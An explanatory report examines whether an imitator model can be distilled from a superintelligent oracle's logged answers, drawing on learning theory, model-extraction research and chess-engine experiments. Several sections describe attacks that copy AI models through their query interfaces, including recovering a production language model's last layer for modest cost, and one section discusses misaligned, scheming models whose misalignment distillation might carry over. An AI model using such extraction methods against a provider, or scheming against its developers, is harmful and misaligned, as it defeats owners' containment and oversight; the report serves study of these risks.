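# Training imitator models on the answers of a superintelligent oracle

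## Oracles, deliverables and imitator models

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that acts only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The proposal responds to the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that such a system would have great power to direct the future according to motives that might be flawed, and noted that getting the motives right had turned out harder than people expected. Confining the system to answers is one way to manage that problem. They concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Later designs added limits, such as a cap on how much information an answer can carry, but nobody has yet built a superintelligent oracle.

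The oracle could also be restricted to giving deliverables, meaning finished results such as a molecule, a proof, an engineering design or a move in a game, with nothing about how it found them. A drug company would get a molecule it could test and sell, but the oracle would not reveal how to design molecules that potent, knowledge that would be just as useful to a poisoner.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described the published idea closest to this policy. A developer can let people use a trained model through a web interface without giving them a file they could copy. Some biological laboratories already work this way, printing DNA to order and screening each order. Shevlane argued that releasing only part of the know-how is no substitute, because there is no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good applications but too little for the bad ones. For example, Microsoft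 researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had the complete model, and the others could do nothing with it.

Structured access therefore needs controls on reproduction as well as use. Screening questions achieves little if a user can build a copy without the screening. The obvious controls on reproduction are to keep the model's weights (its learned numbers) and training code private, and to guard the servers against theft. An oracle's owner who did all of this would still be sending out answers, and a log of questions and deliverables has the form of a labelled training set, with inputs paired with the outputs a model should produce.

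Anyone who holds such a log can train an imitator model on it, that is, a model whose training target is the output of a stronger system, the teacher. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation. When someone copies a model through queries without the owner's consent, security researchers call it model extraction, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, described the usual attack in just these terms: the attacker collects the target model's labels for a set of inputs and trains on them. (In that literature "oracle" means any model that answers queries, however modest.)

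### From a log of answers to a model

Suppose a laboratory has asked an oracle 1,000 questions. Each question describes a protein target and lists ten candidate molecules, and each answer names the candidate that binds the target most tightly. The laboratory would train an imitator on this log as follows.

1. **Collect the pairs.** Call a question x and the oracle's answer y. The laboratory sets 200 pairs aside and trains on the other 800.
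2. **Compute the loss.** The imitator reads x and spreads its probability over the ten candidates. The usual measure of its error is the cross-entropy, H = −Σ y_k log f(x)_k, where f(x)_k is the probability that the imitator gives to candidate k and y_k is the teacher's. If the log holds only the name of the chosen molecule, y_k is 1 for that molecule and 0 for the rest, so the loss is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the oracle's choice. An imitator that knows nothing gives each candidate 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. At a probability of 0.8 the loss is 0.22.
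3. **Update the weights.** Calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss. The training program averages these directions over a small batch of pairs and takes a short step: new weights = old weights − η × average gradient, with η the step size. In batches of 50, one pass through the 800 pairs makes 16 updates, and training usually takes many passes.
4. **Test on new questions.** Random guessing would match the oracle on about 20 of the 200 held-out questions. An imitator that matches it on 150 has learned something that reaches beyond the log. One that does well on the 800 and scores near 20 here has memorised.

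Most deliverables are not multiple choice. A language model writes a molecule or a proof in small pieces called tokens, and the loss becomes −log P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability that the imitator, given the input x, would write the teacher's whole output y. This is called sequence-level distillation, and *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) gives the formula. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

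None of these steps uses the oracle's method. Training moves the imitator towards an internal rule that reproduces the answers. That rule could be the oracle's own or a shortcut that gives the same answers to the questions in the log.

Jagielski and colleagues trained imitators of a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes and is right 95.75% of the time. With 1,000 queries, ordinary training gave an imitator that was right 73.5% of the time. The figure rose to 90.6% when the imitator could also learn from the remaining training photographs, for which the attackers had requested no labels. Learning from an oracle's log is probably harder, because any person can sort such photographs and these attackers had the images on which the original model was trained.

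Distillation began as a way to save computation. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, into smaller and faster models, usually without much loss in performance. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the approach further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and named it distillation.

An experiment published between those two papers helps explain why an oracle's log might be valuable. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana trained a shallow network of about 12 million parameters to recognise speech sounds. Trained on the original labels, it had an error rate of 23.1%. A shallow network of about the same size that imitated an ensemble of nine deeper networks had an error rate of 21.6%, slightly better than a deep network of that size. So the small network could represent the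 better solution, but ordinary training on the original data had failed to find it without the teacher's help. The imitator still did worse than the ensemble, whose error rate was 18.5%. It also learned from the ensemble's detailed scores, which a deliverables-only oracle would not release.

### Three grades of output

**Scores over all options** give an imitator the most information. Instead of naming molecule C, the oracle would report 0.62 for C, 0.30 for F and tiny amounts for the others. From that one answer, the imitator learns that C and F are near-equivalents for this target. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between those probabilities shows a lot about how the classifier generalises. They soften the scores so that such small probabilities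 have more effect in training. A network computes a raw value z_i for each option and turns it into a probability, q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T), where a higher "temperature" T spreads the probability more evenly.

One of their tests shows how much information a teacher's scores can carry. They trained an imitator on a teacher's scores for handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the imitator's training images. The imitator recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set once the researchers had increased its built-in tendency to answer "3", an adjustment they tuned on the test set itself. Everything else it learned about 3s came from the teacher's scores on other digits, such as a 2 that looks slightly like a 3.

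The oracle can also deliver **answers with a reasoning trace**, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Some commercial developers hide this text from their customers. In the molecule example, the trace might describe the shape of the binding site, rule out four candidates as too large and compare the remaining six by charge. The imitator then has a target for each step as well as for the conclusion.

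**Bare answers** give an imitator the least information, and they are all that a deliverables-only oracle would release. Distillation on them is answer-only training. A choice among ten candidates carries at most 3.3 bits, so the whole log of 1,000 answers holds about 3,300 bits, or 415 bytes. Other deliverables carry far more. A proof includes every step of an argument but omits the failed attempts before it, so releasing only deliverables holds back much less in mathematics than in chess.

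The ranking of scores above traces is only approximate. An imitator could easily learn less from ten scores on a multiple-choice question than from a page of working. The ranking is more reliable when a language model releases its scores for every token it writes, including those in the trace. For classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues use a finer, five-level scale, from the label alone up to the raw values for every label, and expect an attacker to generally do better at each higher level.

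### Being right and agreeing with the teacher

Copying accuracy is the share of questions that the imitator gets right. Copying fidelity is the share on which it gives the oracle's answer, errors included. Suppose the oracle is wrong on 10 of the 200 held-out questions. A perfect mimic repeats those 10 errors, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 95%. An imitator that answered all 200 correctly would have 95% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Someone who wants the oracle's abilities needs accuracy, while fidelity matters more to someone who wants to study the oracle's weaknesses on a copy or who fears that the copy will inherit them.

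Training seems unable to produce a perfectly faithful imitator. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing-image classifier, using the teacher's own starting weights and batch order. Fidelity on test images still peaked at 93.7%, because graphics chips introduce small variations. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reported image classifiers that made very different predictions from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them exactly. When teacher and imitator had the same design, the mismatch was associated with better performance on new images.

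The same paper also gives an oracle's owner reason to doubt this reassurance. When the teacher was a large ensemble, well ahead of its imitator, higher fidelity did bring higher accuracy. A superintelligent oracle would be even further ahead, so agreeing with it would be nearly the same as being right.

In language models the link is weaker. Ramesh and colleagues distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation raised the average performance of the smallest by up to 10%. But on mathematical problems they found no statistically significant relation between an imitator's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher, and accurate imitators often did not reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. They compared reasoning by overlap in wording, which counts the same argument in different words as a mismatch, so the real divergence may be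 smaller than they measured. Even so, an imitator can apparently learn to produce the teacher's results without learning its reasoning, and the results are what an outsider with a log of deliverables wants.

With a superhuman teacher, accuracy is also harder to measure than fidelity, because it requires an independent check rather than just more answers from the oracle. A proof checker can verify a proof and a laboratory assay can test a molecule, but a comparable check may not exist for strategic advice.

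### A leak or a safety tool

If an oracle's owner wants to keep dangerous know-how contained, an imitator is a leak, because whoever holds it can ask it anything without having the questions screened. Jagielski and colleagues measured this kind of leak using a model trained on a billion Instagram images that the attackers did not have. After about 130,000 queries, their best imitator reached 64.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compared with 62.5% for the same training on public labels and 84.2% for the original model. The answers did pass on some information from the private data, but gave the imitator only a small part of the original model's lead.

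Other researchers have seen the transfer of ability from a strong system to a weaker one as a way to make AI safer. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed using a superintelligent system to produce small, ignorant ones. MDL stands for minimum description length. Developers would use an AI that can improve AI systems to build the most compact system that can still learn at a superhuman level. Compression tends to remove vocabulary, facts about the world and plans for acting in it, because they take up space and a learner can do without them. The developers would then teach each copy of the learner one narrow field, such as theorem proving or aircraft design. They would control what information goes in, and they could reset the specialist before each task so that it carries nothing over from one task to the next.

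Despite its name, this method differs from training on a teacher's answers. Both assume that a small system can have superhuman competence in one field without the rest of what makes the large one dangerous. Drexler acknowledged that safe specialists might combine into an unsafe whole, that it can be very hard to judge what a system will infer from what it has learned, and that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of means-ends reasoning.

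Redwood Research's 2025 essay *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* concerns imitators in the ordinary sense. It starts from the observation that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, is much more expensive than distilling the resulting abilities into another model. Suppose developers suspect that a powerful model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims they did not intend. They could have it generate records of its work, filter out the suspicious ones and train a weaker model that they trust on the rest. This might work because the developers can have the finished model demonstrate its abilities on almost any tasks they choose, whereas the original training had to use whatever data built those abilities, including tasks on which the model learned to cheat for reward.

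Redwood Research rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising. Some bad behaviour may be too subtle for the filter to catch. Even clean records may contain so much information about the powerful model that training on them recreates its internal structure, including its misalignment. If training any capable system tends to produce a schemer, which works against its developers while appearing to cooperate, distillation would probably produce one too.

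The records in this scheme contain the model's work on a task, whereas a log of deliverables contains only the final results. The essay considers a similar case, in which models reason in internal numbers instead of readable text. Distilling from their inputs and outputs could be much less efficient, though not impossible, because the imitator has more hidden state to learn. An outsider with a log of deliverables has the same problem. The owner's staff avoid it because they can use every grade of output, on questions they choose and in whatever quantity their compute allows, while outsiders get bare answers to as many questions as the owner permits. The owner could therefore use distillation as a safety tool with few resources, while an outsider might still need many to copy the model. How many depends on how much an imitator can learn from a bare answer.

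## What learning theory says about copying from questions and answers

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how many examples and how much computation a learner needs to answer new questions reliably. According to its results, an outsider can copy some systems exactly from a few hundred answers, but even a century of answers would probably not help in copying others.

### A guarantee from counting models

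The simplest guarantee comes from counting the models that an imitator could become. Write H for the set of these candidates and |H| for their number. The trainer picks an error rate ε that is tolerable on new questions, and a small probability δ of ending up with an unlucky, unrepresentative log. Suppose the trainer then finds a candidate that agrees with the oracle on all m examples in the log. If

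m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm, that candidate will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new questions, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove this in a few lines in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes. A bad candidate is one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions. It agrees with the oracle on one random question with probability below 1 − ε, and on m independent questions with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with the oracle on the whole log is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

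Simple rules can be learned from few examples. UW-Madison's slides *Learning Theory Part 1* work through two cases with ε at 5% and δ at 1%. In the first, the rule can require, forbid or ignore each of 100 yes/no features. That gives 3^100 possible rules, and 2,290 examples suffice. In the second, the rule is a small decision tree that uses only two of the 100 features, and 318 examples suffice.

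An imitator with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits of weights, so |H| is 2^16,000,000,000 and ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10^10. At 5% error, about 2.2 × 10^11 examples suffice. The choice of δ hardly matters, since allowing a 1% risk of an unrepresentative sample adds only 92 examples. At a million questions a day, collecting the examples would take about 600 years.

The bound gives a number of examples that is enough for every oracle that some setting of the weights could match, and for every training method that fits the log, so copying a particular oracle may take fewer. Such bounds are generally not tight, according to UW-Madison's slides, which also give a lower bound of (V − 1)/(32ε). Here V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of questions that the candidates can answer in every possible combination. V cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights, so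 for the billion-parameter imitator the lower bound is at most about 10^10. If the class is that flexible, some oracle would take billions of examples to copy, but this does not imply that a useful oracle would.

Starting from a base model can lower the bound on the number of examples needed. Suppose the trainer fixes the base model before seeing the log, and 1,000 bits are enough to describe the change that would turn it into a good imitator. There are at most 2^1000 such changes, so the bound falls to about 14,000 examples. Nobody knows how many bits a real change takes, since ordinary training adjusts every weight and much of that movement may be redundant. But the bound depends on how much the base model lacks, so an imitator's size is a poor guide to how many answers it needs. Eliciting abilities the base model already has should therefore take few examples. If the oracle's chemistry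 is new to the base model, the change could take far more bits to describe, and the bound would rise.

The guarantee also assumes that some candidate matches the oracle perfectly. Without that assumption, 1/ε becomes 1/(2ε²), where ε is now the gap between the error on the log and the error on new questions, and the figure for the billion-parameter model rises tenfold. The guarantee further assumes that the questions in the log are independent and come from the same source as the questions the imitator will face later, so a log of easy questions gives no guarantee about hard ones. Dependence between answers also weakens the guarantee. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) analyses a provider that reuses the same randomness across accounts. In the simplest case, 100 accounts with 1,000 queries each are no more useful to a trainer than one account with 1,000,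 which makes the bound on the gap ten times wider than it would be if the answers were independent.

### Solving for the weights

A customer of an oracle can choose the questions, and sometimes this makes guarantees about random examples irrelevant. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it takes to copy a logistic regression, a simple model that turns d input numbers into a probability:

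p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

The unknowns are the d weights in w and the constant β. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, each scored answer gives one linear equation, and d + 1 answers at random inputs will almost always determine all the unknowns. When d = 2, three queries are enough. If the model returns 0.27 at (0, 0), then β is about −1. A score of 0.73 at (1, 0) then makes the first weight about 2, and a score of 0.12 at (0, 1) makes the second about −1.

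Tramèr and colleagues tested their methods on commercial services by attacking models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They copied two decision trees on BigML's service with 1,150 and 4,013 queries, using a different method that searches for the tree's branches. All the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

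A bare answer gives an attacker less information than a score. In the example, a "no" at (0, 0) shows only that β is negative, so each answer supplies an inequality, while a score supplies an equation. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy models that returned only labels, matching them on more than 99% of possible inputs, but this took up to 100 times more queries. Equation-solving also requires the attacker to know the target's architecture, as the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes. The attacks in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* could often meet this requirement because the services described their models, but outsiders would not know a superintelligent oracle's architecture.

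For large language models, attackers have recovered exact weights only from the last layer. This layer multiplies a hidden state of h numbers by a matrix W to get a score for each of l tokens, where l is much larger than h. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h underlying lists. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, treating each list of scores as one answer. When they queried an open model with h = 2,048, every answer after the first 2,048 was a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can thus find h by counting the independent answers, and can recover W, up to an unknown change of coordinates, by applying a standard decomposition to them.

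They recovered the whole matrix for two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Earlier methods for recovering deeper layers do not work on language models, partly because they rely on changing the input by tiny amounts and a language model accepts only whole tokens. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes one layer deeper by using the shape of the recovered hidden states, which can reveal a bottleneck in that layer, but this is still far from copying the model. All of this work also needs scores, or at least a setting that lets users make particular tokens more or less likely, and a deliverables-only oracle does not have to offer either.

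### Learning the behaviour by asking the right questions

Someone who wants the oracle's abilities doesn't need its weights. The classic result on copying behaviour from chosen questions is Dana Angluin's, from 1987. Her learner tries to copy a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string of symbols, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. The learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string. It can also propose a complete model of the machine and receive either confirmation or a string on which the model is wrong.

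Suppose the hidden machine accepts only strings of a's of even length. The learner asks about the empty string (accepted) and "a" (rejected), so these must lead to different states. It then asks about "aa" (accepted) and "aaa" (rejected), so "aa" behaves like the empty string as far as the learner can tell. It correctly proposes a two-state machine in which each "a" switches the state. With larger machines, each counterexample reveals at least one missing state, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. The total work grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of n and of the length of the counterexamples). An oracle's customer has nobody to confirm proposals, but can test them on random strings and settle for being approximately right.

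In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) extended the idea to systems that generate text randomly. They define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of T characters from an alphabet of size O. A table can represent this distribution, with a column for every possible opening, a row for every possible continuation, and entries giving the probability of that continuation after that opening. The table is enormous, but if it has rank S, then S numbers summarise everything about an opening that affects what comes next. Any text generator that moves randomly between S hidden states (a hidden Markov model) has rank at most S.

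The learner supplies an opening and receives a random continuation, which Liu and Moitra call a conditional query. At each position in the sequence, their algorithm finds a small set of reference openings whose continuations can be weighted and combined to reproduce those of any other opening. It estimates how likely each character is to follow each reference opening, and how to express the extended opening as a weighted combination of the next position's reference openings. The imitator then writes text by keeping track of the weights, and can write any amount without further queries. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η, where η is both the allowed distance from the true distribution and the allowed chance of failure.

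The best empirical evidence on whether real language models are like this comes from Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. They worked with a table of token scores instead of probabilities. They proved that a learner that can request the scores after any text can copy, in polynomial time, any model whose table is close enough to low rank. They also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on a very small language model trained on children's stories, and the resulting copy writes readable but odd sentences.

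The proof requires the approximation error to fall like 1/d^C as the rank d grows, for some large constant C. On OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the measured error falls like about 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times the rank. The theorem therefore does not yet cover the models that motivated it, though they do seem to have the structure it relies on.

These theorems also assume more access than an oracle's owner would have to allow. A conditional query lets the user write the first half of an answer and have the model finish it. An owner can prevent this by accepting only questions and returning only whole answers. The format of the answers can also limit what users learn about the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studied auditors who learn only how a model treats members of one group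 compared with members of another. These auditors could measure unfairness accurately even while several different models remained consistent with every answer. The paper also proved that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method for it. However, someone copying an oracle might be content with any model that fits the answers, and it is hard to see how an oracle asked to design a molecule could give its answer as a comparison between groups.

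### Answers that do not teach

The sample bound covers the number of examples but not the computation needed to find a candidate that fits them. UW-Madison's slides illustrate the difference with rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of required and forbidden features. With 100 features, about 6,700 examples suffice, but finding a rule of this form that fits them is NP-complete in general. A learner can avoid this problem by searching a larger family of rules that contains all of these and is easy to fit. An imitator can often avoid a hardness result in the same way, by representing the oracle's answers in a form the oracle does not use.

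Pseudorandom functions rule out that escape. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build them from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no feasible computation can tell from true randomness. Their construction uses the generator to stretch a secret key to twice its length, then keeps the left half if the first bit of the question is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It repeats this step on the half it kept for each remaining bit of the question, and the half kept after the last bit is the answer.

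Anyone with the key can compute an answer quickly, but someone without it cannot predict the answer to a new question noticeably better than by guessing, even if they choose the questions they learn from and whatever form their imitator takes. This is not for lack of data. A 128-bit key gives 2^128 candidate functions, so fewer than 1,900 examples are enough to determine the function to within 5% error, but finding it from those examples would take an infeasible search through the keys.

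These functions are artificial, but at the end of the 1980s Kearns and Valiant showed that, if certain cryptographic problems such as factoring are hard, learning from random examples is also infeasible for ordinary-looking classes, including logical formulas, shallow networks of threshold units and Angluin's finite automata. In the worst case, even doing slightly better than guessing is infeasible. Automata can therefore be easy to learn for an imitator that chooses its questions but infeasible for one that has only a log. Noisy parities, in which each answer reports whether a hidden subset of the question's bits has an odd sum but is sometimes wrong, are another example. Golowich and colleagues note that even models of logit rank 2 can encode them, which is why their theorem needs queries and not just samples.

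Factoring is a simple example of a task that can remain hard to learn even with an unlimited supply of questions and correct answers. Multiplying two primes, say 101 and 103, gives 10,403, which provides the answer to the question "What are the factors of 10,403?" A laptop can produce millions of such question-answer pairs using primes hundreds of digits long, but no one has learned a fast way to factor from them.

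Suppose an oracle could factor large numbers and sold its answers. Anyone can make pairs that look exactly like the oracle's by multiplying random primes and recording each product with its factors. If a feasible training procedure could turn the oracle's answers for random products into a working imitator, it would work just as well on the homemade pairs, and would produce a fast factoring method without the oracle. So if factoring is hard, each answer breaks one key but is useless as training data for breaking others.

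This is probably the best argument for a deliverables-only policy, but it applies only to questions that a trainer could have generated together with their answers. That excludes, for example, a request to factor a number whose factors nobody knows, chosen because the reply might reveal something about the method. An imitator can also learn the easy part of a hard problem. One that has learned to check for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 can name the smallest prime factor of 73% of whole numbers, and would score well on a careless evaluation. The policy fails completely if someone asks the oracle for a factoring program, because the program is itself the method.

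### Which assumptions still stand

All these hardness results rest on unproved assumptions, and a well-known assumption of the same kind recently turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions on three variables each, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic and OpenAI posted refutations in October 2026, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one on 28 November.

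None of the results above assumed the hypothesis. They assumed that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution, and an algorithm can be much faster than exponential and still be much slower than polynomial. The refutation also does little to help break a cipher with a 128-bit key, because expressing the cipher as a 3-SAT problem takes far more than 128 variables.

Within a day, *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) used the counting method behind the refutations to prove that a computer making no random choices can factor a number N in N^o(1) steps, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. This is a big improvement on the previous proven record of about N^(1/5). But the method is not polynomial-time, and the methods people use in practice, which rely on random choices and unproved shortcuts, were already in the N^o(1) range.

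Rumours of a more serious break followed. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft tracker of the claims, found on 28 November that no laboratory had published a factoring algorithm or broken a real-size key of RSA, the encryption system that depends on factoring. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the best-known person to repeat the rumour, had not seen the work and expected no imminent danger to systems in use. Two days later, in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) responded that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is easy to solve, is still open, and that the security of public-key encryption rests on a separate question. He also finds it puzzling that factoring should be hard, and had joked beforehand that a break wouldn't surprise him. At the end of November 2026 the assumption that factoring is hard had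 not been refuted, though confidence in it was perhaps lower than a year earlier.

A large quantum computer would overturn the assumption that factoring is hard. Ekera (2025) explains that Shor's 1994 algorithm would factor efficiently on one, while ciphers with a shared secret key would be only slightly weaker. Pseudorandom functions are therefore a safer foundation than factoring for the claim that an imitator cannot learn from some answers. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reported in May 2026 that existing machines were still too small and error-prone. The best known algorithm for learning noisy parities already took slightly less than exponential time, so the refutation does little to weaken the assumption that they are hard to learn.

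### Small errors over many steps

The sample bound treats each answer as a single act. But a game, a long proof or a research plan is a sequence of steps, and an imitator's earlier steps affect which situations it faces later. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose an imitator chooses wrongly in 1% of the situations its teacher would encounter, and the task takes 100 steps. After its first mistake, the imitator may be in a situation the teacher never got into, so the log has no examples of what to do there. If every later step then goes wrong too, the imitator averages 37 bad steps per task, compared with one if mistakes didn't affect later steps. In the worst case, the expected number of bad steps grows with εT², where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps.

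Liu and Moitra faced a more severe form of the same problem. Their imitator re-expresses its weights after each character, and repeated multiplication can make the error grow exponentially with the length of the text. To correct for this, the imitator solves an optimisation problem at every step that pulls the estimate back towards a valid distribution. This requires extra computing as it writes, but no further queries.

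A trainer who can keep questioning the teacher has another remedy, which Ross and Bagnell developed with Gordon a year later. The trainer lets the imitator act, collects the situations it gets into, and asks the teacher what to do in them. If the teacher can recover from a mistake with little further loss, the imitator's total loss then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A trainer with only a fixed log cannot use this method because it requires new answers. An owner who notices someone asking about strange situations that look like the result of mistakes may therefore be seeing the method in use.

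More recent theory gives an owner less reason to hope that long tasks are safe from copying. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the quadratic growth is not inevitable for imitators trained on whole demonstrations with the logarithmic loss that language models ordinarily use. The number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task if the class of candidate imitators contains the teacher and does not itself get larger with length, and if the total reward at stake stays fixed. The Ross and Bagnell bound assumes only a given error rate per step, but training on complete sequences controls more than that rate.

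How much compounding errors matter depends on the deliverable. Choosing one molecule from ten is a single step, so errors can't compound. A wrong step invalidates a formal proof, but a proof checker will catch it and the imitator can try again, so compounding errors waste computing more than they prevent success. They would do the most damage in a deliverable like a long business strategy, where nobody notices the first mistake until much later.

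### Copying a player and copying a learner

Even a perfect imitator of the oracle's answers might lack the oracle's ability to improve. In a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation captures what a system can do at one moment but not the process by which it gets better.

The standard illustration is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A finished AlphaZero maps positions to moves, and nobody in the debate doubts that an imitator could learn that mapping from enough examples. But training AlphaZero was a different process. It searched ahead before each move, using thousands of evaluations by its neural network, and it repeatedly adjusted the network's weights after games, over millions of games.

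Forum debaters illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose AlphaZero is trained to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stopped. An imitator is given the complete history, with every intermediate version from beginner to grandmaster. The imitator's weights are then frozen, and it has to carry on the improvement to 3500, a level at which it would take over 99% of the points against the 2500-rated version. Sceptics are sure that this would fail. The imitator would have to reproduce, in its temporary internal activity alone, what AlphaZero achieved by rewriting its weights millions of times.

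The main objection is that a language model can write notes, read them back and build on them, so it is not limited to its internal activity. Some participants think reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes that it understands quickly. One described how a language model might run AlphaZero's procedure in text, listing positions, looking a few moves ahead and revising its estimates. Byrnes replies that notes are just more text. He argues that if a model with no training in linear algebra were given a shelf of textbooks on it, the model would have to make sense of the whole subject from scratch for every word it produced, in the limited number of steps that one pass through the network allows. He predicts that it would never get far, though nobody has run this experiment.

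Part of his case was that language models had been poor at inventing new concepts. That looks weaker after a year in which AI systems found results like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The narrower point about frozen weights seems partly right. A log of an oracle's answers contains the products of its learning, and there is no particular reason why training on them should also give the imitator the oracle's learning process.

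This is only modestly reassuring for someone trying to contain dangerous know-how. A poisoner who wants potent molecules doesn't need a system that can go on to master another field. The argument also applies only to pure imitation. A trainer can use an oracle's answers to get an imitator to a high level, then switch to ordinary reinforcement learning, with a laboratory test or a proof checker supplying the reward. The improvement after that would come from the trainer's own learning code, as it did for AlphaZero.

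### Which kind of answers an oracle would give

An oracle's answers about molecules could be like the small decision tree, with a few regularities that a good chemistry model has nearly learned already, or like factoring, where no answer helps predict another. A real oracle would probably be easy to copy in some fields and impossible in others, or easy to copy on a field's ordinary questions and impossible on the ones people most want answered.

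No theorem can tell us in advance which answers can be learned. The guarantees assume that the answers come from a class with low rank or few candidates, and they don't provide a way to check this for a system whose workings are secret. Failed attempts at copying are also poor evidence that a system can't be copied, since answers from a pseudorandom function look just like answers from a rule that nobody has found yet. Success is more informative, because if an imitator does well on held-out questions, then questions of that kind were learnable with that base model and that many answers, regardless of the worst-case results. Nobody can run this test on a superintelligent oracle, but it is possible with systems that already exceed people in one narrow field.

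## Experiments with superhuman chess engines and protein structure predictors

Chess engines and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, are the closest existing substitutes for an oracle. Engines play far better than any person, and AlphaFold produces in bulk a kind of result that can take a laboratory years to obtain. Neither explains its answers. Researchers have trained imitators on both, but these fields are narrow and every question in them has the same form, so imitation should be easier there than with an oracle that takes questions about anything.

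### Fifteen billion labels from Stockfish

Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine, chooses its moves by searching through long sequences of moves and replies and scoring the positions they lead to. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a neural network could learn to reproduce the results of this search without searching. They extracted about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million games people played on the website Lichess. They gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning for each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion training labels and would have taken a single processor 24 years.

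Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score c into a winning chance with a standard formula:

win % = 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

An advantage of one pawn (c = 100) corresponds to a win percentage of 59%. The network was trained to predict which of 128 equal bins between 0% and 100% contained the win percentage for a given position and move. The loss was cross-entropy, with the target slightly blurred to give some credit to neighbouring bins.

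The largest network had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, it predicts the chance of winning for each legal move (typically about 30) and plays the one with the highest chance, without examining the opponent's replies. It still solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which requires a complete sequence of correct moves. Its teacher solved 99.8%. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the result. The network learned a good deal of tactics and strategy from labels that contained no instruction in either.

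### Two ratings for one network

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available game points. This is 64% for a 100-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. In blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess, the 270-million-parameter network reached 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It reached only 2299 against other programs there, and the researchers used that rating to set the scale of a separate engine tournament.

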